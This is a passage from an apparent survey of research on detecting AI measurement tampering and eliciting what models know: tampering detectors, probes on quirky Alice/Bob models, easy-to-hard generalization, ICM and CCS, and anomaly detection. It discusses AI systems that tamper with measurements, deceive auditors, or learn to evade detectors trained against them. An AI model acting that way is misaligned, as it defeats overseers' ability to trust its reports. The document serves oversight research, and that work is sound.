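T⁺ and U⁺ are the trusted and untrusted positives. Every untrusted positive gets the label 0, whether it is real or fake. The assumption is that fake positives look less like trusted examples than real ones do. Training excludes negative examples because they are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

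The detector's optimal score for an example is the share of trusted examples among all those that look like it. The diamond training data contain 2,500 trusted positives, 8,000 untrusted real positives and 2,000 untrusted fake ones. If a type of program accounts for 500 trusted positives and 500 untrusted real ones, its score should be 0.5. A type that occurs only in the untrusted set should score 0, even if the diamond is safe in all those programs.

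This may make dirtiness probing easy on the diamond dataset. Every fake positive contains at least one hard template, while a real positive may contain none. The evaluation data also favor the method, because Roger and colleagues removed programs where the diamond was safe but some measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone, as when a protector adds a decoy to a vault that nobody manages to rob. They reasoned that a detector could be useful whether or not it flagged such cases. The scores therefore don't show whether a detector would confuse harmless decoys with theft.

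### Erasing the measurements

Real and fake positives have identical measurements, so the direction for "all measurements are good" can't separate them. Probing after concept erasure therefore deletes that direction from the activations and fits a probe to what remains.

Roger and colleagues first average the activations of untrusted positives and of untrusted examples with at least one bad measurement, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction d. After scaling d to length 1, which gives n, they replace each activation vector h by

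h − (h·n)n.

After this erasure, no linear probe on the untrusted examples can recover whether all measurements were good. The last step is to fit a probe to the altered activations of the trusted examples, with the usual label a. This works only if those activations still encode the truth.

A toy case with two numbers per example shows how it could. Let A be 1 if all measurements are good and Y be 1 if the diamond is there, and suppose that the activations consist of just these two. Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0), and the remaining examples at (0, 0). If 80% of the untrusted positives are real, the average positive is at (1, 0.8), and so d = (1, 0.8). Deleting this direction leaves one usable quantity, proportional to Y − 0.8A:

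- It is 0.2 for a real positive.
- It is −0.8 for a fake positive.
- It is 0 when the diamond is gone and the measurements show it.

The trusted set contains only real positives and honest negatives, so the probe learns that 0.2 is good and 0 is bad. A fake positive at −0.8 then gets the lowest score. In this toy case, the erasure removed the wrong answer but also pushed the fake positives to the other side of the negatives.

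However, the probe learns from a gap of only 0.2. The gap is 1 − r, where r is the share of untrusted positives that are real. It grows to 0.5 when half of the positives are fake. When none are fake, it vanishes because d contains all of the truth and the erasure removes it. The technique should therefore work best when tampering is common.

### Leaving out the ambiguous examples

Exclusion fine-tuning relies on a guess about how the model makes its predictions. The guess is that the model computes whether the diamond is there, separately detects signs that each measurement has been tampered with, and predicts that a measurement will look good if either the diamond or the relevant sign is present. The model could then predict that all the measurements will look good either because the diamond is there or because every measurement shows signs of tampering, and a good detector would use only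 the diamond.

The technique continues to train the "all good" output, but without the untrusted positives:

average over T and U⁻ of BCE(p₀, a) + average over T and U of Σᵢ BCE(pᵢ, mᵢ).

U⁻ is the set of untrusted examples with at least one bad measurement. The diamond is almost never safe in these examples. In the examples that remain for training the "all good" output, all the measurements are good only if the diamond is safe. The model can fit these labels using only whether the diamond is safe, so the link from the clues to this output may fade. The model is still trained on individual measurements in all examples, to keep the underlying features from fading too.

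This formula follows the appendix of Roger and colleagues' paper. Their main text reverses the exclusion, leaving out untrusted examples with a bad measurement. That can't be what they meant, because the fake positives would then stay in training with the label "all good". In their runs, they used a simpler version that trained the "all good" output only on trusted examples.

The idea fails if the model computes in a different order, for example by predicting each measurement first and then checking whether all the predictions are good. That procedure also gives the right answer on every remaining example, so training creates no pressure to change it, and the detector still classifies a fake positive as good.

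Even where the technique works, the explanation that training on individual measurements preserves the useful features may be wrong. On the diamond dataset, the technique reached an AUROC of 0.89. Roger and colleagues also ran a version that trained only the "all good" output, not the individual measurements, on everything except the untrusted positives. If the explanation were right, this version should have done worse, but it reached 0.90.

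### Results on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues compared each technique with a probe trained on the true labels of untrusted examples. Developers could not have this probe in practice, but it serves as a ceiling by indicating how much information about the truth a linear probe can extract from the activations.

On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines: probing for evidence of tampering (AUROC 0.93), dirtiness probing (0.91), exclusion fine-tuning (0.89), and probing after concept erasure. An AUROC of 0.93 means that a random fake positive outscores a random real one about one time in fourteen. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how much room this leaves for improvement, writing in their results section that no technique comes close to the ceiling and in their summary table that all four do.

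In a follow-up test, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words from the templates, with randomly chosen letters, so the model could no longer use what it knew about Python. The results were still quite similar. The detectors may therefore depend largely on regularities in how the programs were generated, and real episodes might not have those regularities.

On the stories, probing for evidence did best, and dirtiness probing and erasure did somewhat worse. All three beat the baselines but fell well short of the almost perfect ceiling. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. Probes fitted only on trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank forged profits above real ones.

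Roger and colleagues explain the reversal only in general terms. They say that some feature separates real from fake positives, but in the opposite direction to the one the trusted set suggests. One guess is that this feature is how competent and detailed the plan is. The trusted stories are in simple English and contain no forgery, so a probe might learn that a competent, detailed plan means the AI will reach its target. Many fake positives describe a forged bank website in great detail, and such a probe would score them higher than a clumsy plan for an honest business.

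On text properties, probing for evidence again did notably better than the baselines. Dirtiness probing also beat them, but both methods stayed well below the ceiling. The text-property measurements can disagree by chance, so disagreement is much weaker evidence of tampering than it is in the vault.

No technique beat the simple baselines on function correctness, and exclusion fine-tuning and the probing techniques did worse. Roger and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of the task, since even the ceiling was low. The task's structure is also wrong for probing for evidence. Nearly half of the untrusted functions (45%) pass some tests and fail others, usually because of an ordinary bug, so the probe learns to recognise half-broken code. A model could also predict the test results by checking whether the lines each test runs contain a mistake, without judging whether the function is correct.

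It's unclear whether these failures are due to weak techniques or flawed datasets. Roger and colleagues note that neither text properties nor function correctness includes cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence behind, and they consider this omission unrealistic. But they describe function correctness as the only dataset close to a problem practitioners are likely to face soon. The best results come from the least realistic dataset, which is a reason not to expect an AUROC of 0.93 elsewhere.

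### How common the tampering is

A developer doesn't know what share of the untrusted positives are fake, so a technique that works only at certain shares is risky. Roger and colleagues varied this share on the diamond dataset. Both probing for evidence and dirtiness probing stayed accurate across the range. Probing after concept erasure did better than either when fake positives were common relative to real ones, as the toy case above suggests.

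They recommend either a technique that works across the range, as probing for evidence somewhat does, or a combination of techniques with different weaknesses, such as probing for evidence and erasure. A developer could treat an episode as suspicious if either detector flags it, which would catch more tampering but also reject more honest work.

The share also affects whether the detector has any useful examples to learn from. Probing for evidence requires examples with inconsistent measurements, and the diamond data contain about 3,000 such untrusted examples. A system trained hard to produce good measurements might leave very few, which is one reason Roger and colleagues suggest deliberately creating examples of partial tampering.

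### Setting a threshold without labels

Developers can compare detectors by AUROC, but to reject suspicious episodes they also need a cutoff. They can choose one from the untrusted scores, even without labels. If the detector works, the scores of untrusted positives form two humps, a lower-scoring one for fake positives and a higher-scoring one for real positives.

Roger and colleagues fitted a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, to these scores, and treated the lower curve as the fake positives. They wanted a cutoff that would let through 5% of the fakes. In a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, 5% of the values lie above

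μ + 1.645σ.

If the lower curve had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff would be about −0.36, and the developer would reject everything below it.

When Roger and colleagues checked the cutoffs against the true labels, they found that the evidence probe missed 3.8% of the fake positives and the dirtiness probe missed 3.5%. Both rates are reasonably close to the 5% target, but because they fall below it, the cutoffs reject more real positives than necessary. At a rate of 3.8%, 76 out of 2,000 fake positives would go undetected.

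This result is useful because the method needs no labelled examples of tampering, but it depends on the scores forming two distinct humps. If an AI tampered in several different ways, the fake positives might form several clusters, and one of them could overlap with the real positives. Roger and colleagues expect real datasets to be harder for this reason. The fit might also miss the lower hump if tampering were rare, because that hump would contain few scores.

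### When the text reveals what the auditor will find

Roger and colleagues found a weakness in probing for evidence. The probe stopped working when they added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, even though this information seems like it should help.

A probe could fit all of its training examples by learning either to detect tampering or to predict whether the auditor will find evidence of it. The trusted stories contain no tampering, and the auditor finds no evidence of any. The untrusted stories with inconsistent measurements contain tampering, and the auditor finds evidence of it. The two rules give different answers for fake positives, where the AI has tampered but fooled every check, so the auditor finds nothing. A probe that learned to predict the auditor's findings would classify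 these stories as clean.

The added passage made the second rule very easy to learn because it contained the answer. Measurement prediction probably added to the problem, since detecting whether an auditor will notice anything helps a model predict the auditor's report. When Roger and colleagues skipped this step and trained the entire model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering, some versions reached an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95. Training the entire model after it had learned to predict the measurements gave no such improvement over the probe.

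Real plans won't usually state whether the auditor will be fooled, and Roger and colleagues call the variant quite unrealistic. However, a capable model might work out the answer itself. An AI that plans to deceive an auditor has reason to consider whether the deception will succeed, and its conclusion would be in its activations just as if the story had stated it. The problem could therefore become more serious as models get better at predicting their overseers.

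### Is tampering an easier problem than weak supervision in general?

Tampering detection is one of many problems in which a strong model has to learn from a supervisor that understands less than it does. A team at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalization and studied it by training strong language models on labels from weaker ones. On some tasks, the strong model became more accurate when training also rewarded it for being confident. The team hoped that the truth would be more prominent in the strong model than the weak supervisor's mistakes.

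Greenblatt (2023) argues in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that tampering detection is more likely to succeed than weak-to-strong generalization in general. The measurements would be good enough without tampering, so a detector only has to recognise interference rather than correct every honest mistake a weak supervisor might make. Interference may leave evidence when it fails, and it may make the measurements agree for a different reason than usual. A model's confidence offers no comparable clue, because the model might represent "what humans think" as confidently as it represents the truth.

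The argument is plausible, but "interference" is hard to define, and Greenblatt concedes that there is no precise definition for deciding whether a given dataset has the required structure. The function correctness results show why this can matter, because unit tests look like multiple measurements of one outcome but their disagreements had little to do with tampering. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the approach is not general, since many tasks have no set of measurements that would be sufficient even without tampering.

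*Telling FIBS* (2026) instead describes probes trained on a large and varied set of falsehoods that contradict text in the model's context. That text alone determines which statements are false, so the same dataset can be used for many models, and nobody has to establish separately what a competent model believes. To monitor an AI agent, the researchers ask a specific follow-up question about each step of its work and apply the probe. This avoids the need to collect inconsistent measurements, but the probe has to generalize from statements that contradict a text to sabotage in an agent's actions.

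### Training against the detector

All the results on the four datasets date from 2023 and come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues list as a key limitation that the examples were fixed in advance, so no AI had any incentive to evade the detector. They hope developers will eventually use such a detector during training, lowering the reward when it finds signs of tampering.

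If tampering is the easiest way to get a high reward, penalising the kinds that the detector recognises could lead the system to tamper in other ways that have the same effects but that the detector misses. On the other hand, tampering may be so different from honest work inside the model that a fixed detector can recognise it in any form. The four datasets can't settle this question, because all of the tampering in them came from templates and prompts that the researchers wrote.

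Roger and colleagues think a detector can miss some tampering at first, as long as the techniques are improved by learning from failures and the share of tampering gradually falls to zero. But it is hard to learn from failures that nobody has identified. The 76 undetected fakes in the example above would earn full reward, so training would teach the system to produce more like them, and the 3.8% measured on the old fakes would no longer apply to the new ones.

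## Training probes on easy questions with reliable labels

Tampering detectors can learn from measurements even when nobody has checked the outcome, but many questions have no measurements. Someone who wants to know whether a chemical is safe or a proof is valid may have only a model's answer and some easier questions that people can answer reliably. They can fit a probe to the model's activations on the easy questions and apply it to the hard ones, hoping it will show what the model knows even where the model gives a wrong answer.

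The model will usually answer the easy questions correctly, so a probe trained on them could learn either whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true. To find out which one the probe learns, researchers need a model that knows the answer but says something else.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues made such models, which they call "quirky", by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. Asked whether Sydney is in the northern hemisphere, a quirky model should answer no for Alice and yes for Bob, whose rule is that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

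Each of the twelve datasets has its own faulty rule. In arithmetic, Bob accepts the correct result with one added to its first digit, so he thinks 120 + 45 is 265. The rules are systematic because real errors in training data often are. For logical implication, Bob looks only for words such as "not" and "never", a rule Mallen and colleagues took from a known flaw in how people had written the examples.

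They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models. They then fitted probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. In the most demanding version, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check that a model is truthful on easy questions and wants to use the probe on hard questions where the model may not be truthful.

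### The probes

All seven kinds of probe are linear and read the activations of a single layer. Three of them read the activations at the end of the question:

- Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, with a small penalty for large weights.
- Difference-in-means averages the activations of the true examples and of the false ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction.
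- Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference but adjusts it for how the activations vary within each class.

The other four use contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two copies of the same question, one with "true" added to the end and the other with "false", and the probe reads the activations at that last word. Logistic regression and difference-in-means can both use contrast pairs by joining the two lists of activations into one.

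The remaining two probes don't need labels to find a direction. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two copies, CCS minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The other label-free probe, CRC, takes the difference between the activations of the two copies and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Neither method identifies which end of its direction means "true", so Mallen and colleagues used the labelled easy questions to determine this.

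### Which layer to read

Probes trained on labels depend heavily on the choice of layer. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's answers usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's contexts. In later layers, some switched to Bob's answer, presumably because those layers are closer to the model's output. Early layers contained little useful information.

Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best one. A layer l qualifies if

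AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5),

where every AUROC comes from held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions. Suppose the best layer reaches 0.90. The threshold is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. If layer 10 reaches 0.85, layer 14 reaches 0.88 and layer 24 reaches 0.90, the rule picks layer 14.

A developer could apply this rule without any labels from the untrusted context. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen which layers transferred well in these same models, so it has been tested less independently than the probes. The natural alternative, picking the layer with the best score on trusted questions, could easily select a probe that matches the model's output, whether or not that output is true.

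### Performance gap recovered

An AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions could be good or bad, depending on how much the model knows. Mallen and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the last layer in Alice's contexts with correct labels, and it approximates how well the model does when it answers truthfully. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, so it shows how well someone would do by believing Bob. A PGR of 0 means the probe being tested is no better than the untruthful output, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as the truthful output.

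On the hard questions the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. A probe that recovers 75% of the gap therefore has an AUROC of

0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.785.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, produced this result. It recovered 89% when the questions were not also harder than the training questions.

The missing quarter is mostly due to the probe fitted on easy trusted questions, which doesn't quite find the best direction for reading the right answer from the model's activations. The activations still contain that answer when the model answers as Bob, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own contexts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 reached in Alice's.

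### Where the recovery is poor

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the results for logistic regression on contrast pairs.

| Dataset | Bob's faulty rule | Recovered from Alice to Bob | Recovered from Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | Is it in the eastern hemisphere? | 91% | 92% |
| Sentiment of a review | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 92% | 92% |
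| Multiplication | First digit raised by one | 90% | 88% |
| Logical implication | Does the second sentence contain a negation? | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | First digit raised by one | 92% | 81% |
| Squaring | First digit raised by one | 80% | 75% |
| Modular addition | First digit raised by one | 71% | 73% |
| Subtraction | First digit raised by one | 94% | 49% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Does the passage contain the proposed answer? | 77% | 40% |

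Probes do almost as well on harder questions as on easy ones for hemispheres, sentiment and multiplication. Most of the drop is in subtraction and science. The drop in science may be because the researchers ranked the questions by how well the Pythia models answered them. If those models were biased towards "yes", the easy questions would include few false statements, and a probe would have few false examples to learn from. In that case, a better balanced trusted set might recover much more than 40%.

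The table leaves out three datasets. The easy questions about city populations all have the same answer, and the PGR for state capitals and book authors is mostly noise. On capitals, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, so the denominator is only 0.04. The reported PGR of −1.03 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, only about 0.04 below the floor. On authors, the floor and ceiling are both 0.64 because the models had barely learned Bob's rule. Papers that report a PGR should also report the floor and ceiling.

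Mallen and colleagues normally fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76% (both figures exclude the largest model). Recovery tended to increase with the ability of the underlying model, which is encouraging for using probes on stronger systems.

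### Choosing examples for a method that ignores labels

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones. Its AUROC fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. The share of the gap that CRC recovered fell from 54% to 36%. The fits on all the questions did worse even though the researchers helped them by using the correct answers to Bob's hard questions to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

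This result is odd because the main attraction of these methods is that they can use unlabelled data. CCS does not use the labels to find its direction, so the gain must come from which examples are in the set. One explanation is that other features also vary a lot in a mixed collection, such as whose name is in the prompt and whether the answer fits Bob's rule, and the method finds one of those instead of correctness. A clean set has fewer such features.

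An experiment with different wordings fits this explanation. When a mixture of at least ten formats in varied styles replaced the single prompt format for Mistral 7B, CCS, still fitted on Alice's easy questions, fell from 67% to −1%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, presumably because fitting it to labels kept it from relying on the wording.

One advantage of the label-free probes was that their performance on trusted questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well, and they rarely switched to Bob's answers. Some supervised probes scored well on trusted questions but matched Bob's answers on the hard ones. A developer who can only test on trusted questions would therefore know more about how a CCS probe will transfer than about how a supervised one will, although the CCS probe would probably be worse.

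### What the quirky models leave out

Fine-tuning rewarded these models for answering Alice's questions correctly, including the hard ones, so training favored keeping a representation of the correct answer and using it. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but happens to give correct answers on everything people can check. This is the human simulator from the Alignment Research Center's report, and none of these experiments tested a probe on a model that works this way.

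The models also had to keep track of only two characters. A language model trained on ordinary text can imitate a great many people, and it is implausible that its activations contain what each of them would say about every question. The truth may be an exception, but it was not the only thing that persisted across contexts in these two-character settings. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts also tended to work in Alice's contexts.

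### Does training on easy questions work more generally?

Experiments with the quirky models test whether a probe still tracks the truth when the model stops giving true answers. A larger body of research tests the simpler question of whether a model trained on easy questions does well on hard ones, and the results conflict.

Hase and colleagues got the best-known optimistic result in 2024. They compared models given easy examples, hard examples or none, always testing on hard questions, and calculated the supervision gap recovered:

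SGR = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none).

When Hase and colleagues put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B, the SGR was between 70% and 100% for every measure of human difficulty they tried. Linear probes trained on 160 examples gave similar results. They suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teaching it new skills, and that this barely depends on the examples' difficulty. They also tried prompts with the right format but trivially simple content. Performance varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the model was not just learning how to lay out an answer.

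Recovery declined when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college-level science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74%, and training on third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

Kordi and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They divided six benchmarks into ten equal bins by difficulty, which they had estimated using thousands of language models. They then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Over large gaps, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning. On a broad exam benchmark, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit quickly disappeared in the harder half.

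Training on hard questions did not solve the problem. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy questions. Kordi and colleagues conclude that training data should cover a range of difficulties. They also cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples did best, so researchers also disagree about whether easy or hard examples are more useful.

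A more recent result is somewhere in between. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's judgement of them. Students trained on grade-school word problems finished within two points of students trained on extremely hard mathematics, but both generally trailed students trained on a more varied mixture. However, the teacher was available at every level of difficulty, and the builder of a trusted set has no such source of supervision.

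### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what "easy" means. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues used models' success rates, and the two kinds of measure hardly agree. For example, the hardest bin for models included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. If a training set that is easy for people contains many questions that are hard for models, a model trained on it has in effect trained on some hard questions, so its success on other hard questions is less surprising.

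This is a reason to use Hase and colleagues' result as a guide for building trusted sets, since people can only label questions that they find easy. But it also means that the result depends on the mixture of questions that the model finds easy and hard. A developer who kept only the questions that the model also finds easy might lose some of the benefit.

The studies also tested difficulty gaps of different sizes. Hase and colleagues divided most datasets into easy, medium and hard, while Kordi and colleagues used ten bins, which allow much larger jumps. Hase and colleagues' third-grade result points in the same direction as Kordi and colleagues' findings, and both groups say so.

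The biggest difference may be the measure of success. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly without training, 61% after training on easy questions and 61.2% after training on hard ones. The SGR is 1 / 1.2, or 83%, so easy data looks nearly as good as hard data. Kordi and colleagues would measure a gain of one percentage point, which makes easy data look nearly useless. Both descriptions are correct, because the SGR can be high either when training on easy questions works or when training on easy or hard questions makes little difference.

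The studies' different starting points give this worry some basis. Hase and colleagues' main results come from a base model, which has only learned to continue text and may need examples to recognize what kind of answer is expected. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so a few examples had less to bring out. They also adjusted all the weights for five passes through a bin. For grade-school science, a bin contains only 117 questions, and training that heavily on so few can damage abilities the model already had.

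A probe cannot do that kind of damage because it does not change the model, so the results on prompting and probing seem more relevant to ELK than those on fine-tuning. The warning about large gaps still applies. Both studies are also limited because their hard questions had known answers. Hase and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as open scientific problems.

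These recovery figures also can't be compared with those for the quirky models, because the SGR and the PGR measure the gap from different floors. The SGR's floor is a model's best performance without examples, while the PGR's is the performance of a model giving Bob's answers.

### Doing without labels

A model that already has the knowledge may also be able to supply the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels a dataset without using any correct answers. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other.

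For a labelled dataset D, the score is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions in D.

The probabilities come from a pretrained model with the other examples in its prompt, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high if the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. If three correct calculations have the label "true" and two incorrect ones have the label "false", the model can confidently predict the label of a sixth. The second part is needed because giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same question that both have the label "true".

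The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U goes up. If U goes down by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T). This lets the search escape early mistakes, and T gradually falls so that the search accepts decreases in U less often over time.

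Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on the usual ones:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy of a CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? (often about common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a word problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
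| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not given |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 53.0% |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, ICM came within about one point of training on correct labels. The blog posts are closer to the problem ELK addresses, because people judged only 60% of them correctly. A trusted set labeled by those people would have contained many errors, yet ICM did nearly as well on the posts as training on correct labels.

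Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their results, so they removed the labels from the data files and had a team member replicate the findings with different code. To check whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well, they also corrupted correct labels at random until these were only as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from the corrupted labels. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. This could be a problem as well as a strength, because labels that reflect a model's slightly wrong idea of the truth would look just as coherent as correct ones.

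They also designed a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun was labelled as better, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a language model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. A few labelled examples could have helped identify that rule.

### Three stress tests

The poems are artificial, but the same weakness could appear in ordinary data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition behind CCS. For example, "the professor agrees with this answer" is as consistent as "this answer is true", since the professor can't agree with both an answer and its opposite. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

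Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, extended this criticism to methods that use easy labelled questions. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth tends to be the most prominent feature, true and false examples are balanced, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets that lack these properties.

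Their easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Most of the test tasks are very different from this, although adding more sets of simple statements made little difference in early trials. The unsupervised methods included CCS, a probe much like CRC, and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. The researchers also tried mixed methods. One trained a probe simultaneously on the CCS loss for the hard questions and the labels for the easy ones. Others combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or its accuracy on the easy set.

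| Test | Easy-to-hard probe | Unsupervised methods | Mixed methods and ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether political statements are factually correct | Followed political leaning more than correctness | Same | Same, except for ensembles built from principal components |
| Judging whether comments are sexually explicit | Followed toxicity at least about as much | Same, except for bootstrapped prompting | Same |
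| Detecting malicious commands when the unlabelled data are 99% or 100% safe (AUROC) | 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, 0.67 with the 8B model | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |
| Share of score variation that comes from answerable questions (ideal: near 100%) | Below 60% | Below 60% | Below 60% |

In the simplest test of prominent features, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a word problem. When the prompt also mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Correct labels on the easy set did not prevent the larger drop, because a probe trained on statements about the sizes of numbers can fit those labels without separating what is true from what a professor believes.

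Labels on easy questions helped most when the data were imbalanced. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer, some of which downloaded and executed a malicious file. A developer looking for sabotage will mostly have harmless examples, and unsupervised methods have trouble separating two classes when one is rare. The easy-to-hard probe was not trained on these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. But it reached only 0.67 with the smaller model, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data, so training on reliable labels from a distant task did not always beat unsupervised training on the target task.

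On word problems, CCS got significantly worse when all the unlabelled solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when all of them were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising and don't have an explanation for it.

For the last test, they mixed word problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. If G and P are the two sets of scores and X is an equal mixture of them, the measure of success is

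½ Var(G) / Var(X).

If the averages are equal and the scores for solutions have a variance of 4 and those for opinions a variance of 1, the measure is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the word problems, but none of the easy-to-hard, unsupervised or mixed methods reached 60% on this measure. Someone using them would get a confident score for an opinion and be unable to tell that it was meaningless.

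This test is the least realistic of the three, as Canavan and colleagues admit. Word problems and political opinions look so different that some methods just separated the two. A test that mixed questions a model can answer with similar ones it can't would be more informative.

### Are trusted labels still necessary?

The stress tests do not refute the results for ICM, because Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. Their closest substitute was bootstrapped prompting. In earlier work, several of the same researchers had found that it produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. In the stress tests, it failed on political statements and was overconfident about opinions, but it was the only method that handled the comments.

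ICM could still fail in the same ways. Labels that follow political leaning would be easy to predict from one another and need not contradict each other, so ICM's score would not rule them out. Imbalance may be a worse problem, because ICM treats identical labels across a dataset as a sign that the search has collapsed, even though that labelling is correct when every command in the dataset is harmless.

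The near-tie on TruthfulQA and GSM8K therefore shows that labels can be unnecessary when the model would pick out truth anyway. Without some correct answers, it is hard to know whether this condition holds for a new task, and Wen and colleagues needed correct labels to show that their method had worked. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method can fail unnoticed.

Trusted labels are probably most valuable for ruling out specific wrong features. If a developer suspects that a method might follow a professor's opinion, she can add easy questions on which the professor is wrong. This only works for features she has thought of, so she could also compare an easy-to-hard probe with an unsupervised method and investigate where they disagree. Mallen and colleagues note that a method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.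 But on the political statements, the two kinds of method made the same mistake, so their agreement would have been misleading.

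## Using trusted examples as a record of normal behaviour

A probe has to pick out the truth from everything else a model represents. Developers can avoid this problem by recording how the model behaves on trusted examples and checking whether it behaves the same way on new ones. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained the idea in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, using the example of a widget factory. Nobody can list every way a widget might be faulty, but the average widget is fine, so the factory can measure each one and reject any that are far from average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same check to a model's reasoning instead of its outputs.

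### The usual reason

The Alignment Research Center proposed the method in 2022 for the diamond in the vault. When the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, it predicts that millions of pixels will form a picture of a diamond, that several cameras will show it from consistent angles, and that it will stay in the same place from one frame to the next. This combination would almost never happen by chance, so something in the model's computation must produce it. On trusted examples, the explanation might be that the model simulates light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

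Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation no longer applies. If he had tampered with the camera instead, the explanation would fail because the camera would no longer be picking up light from the diamond. ARC suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the camera still shows it for the usual reason.

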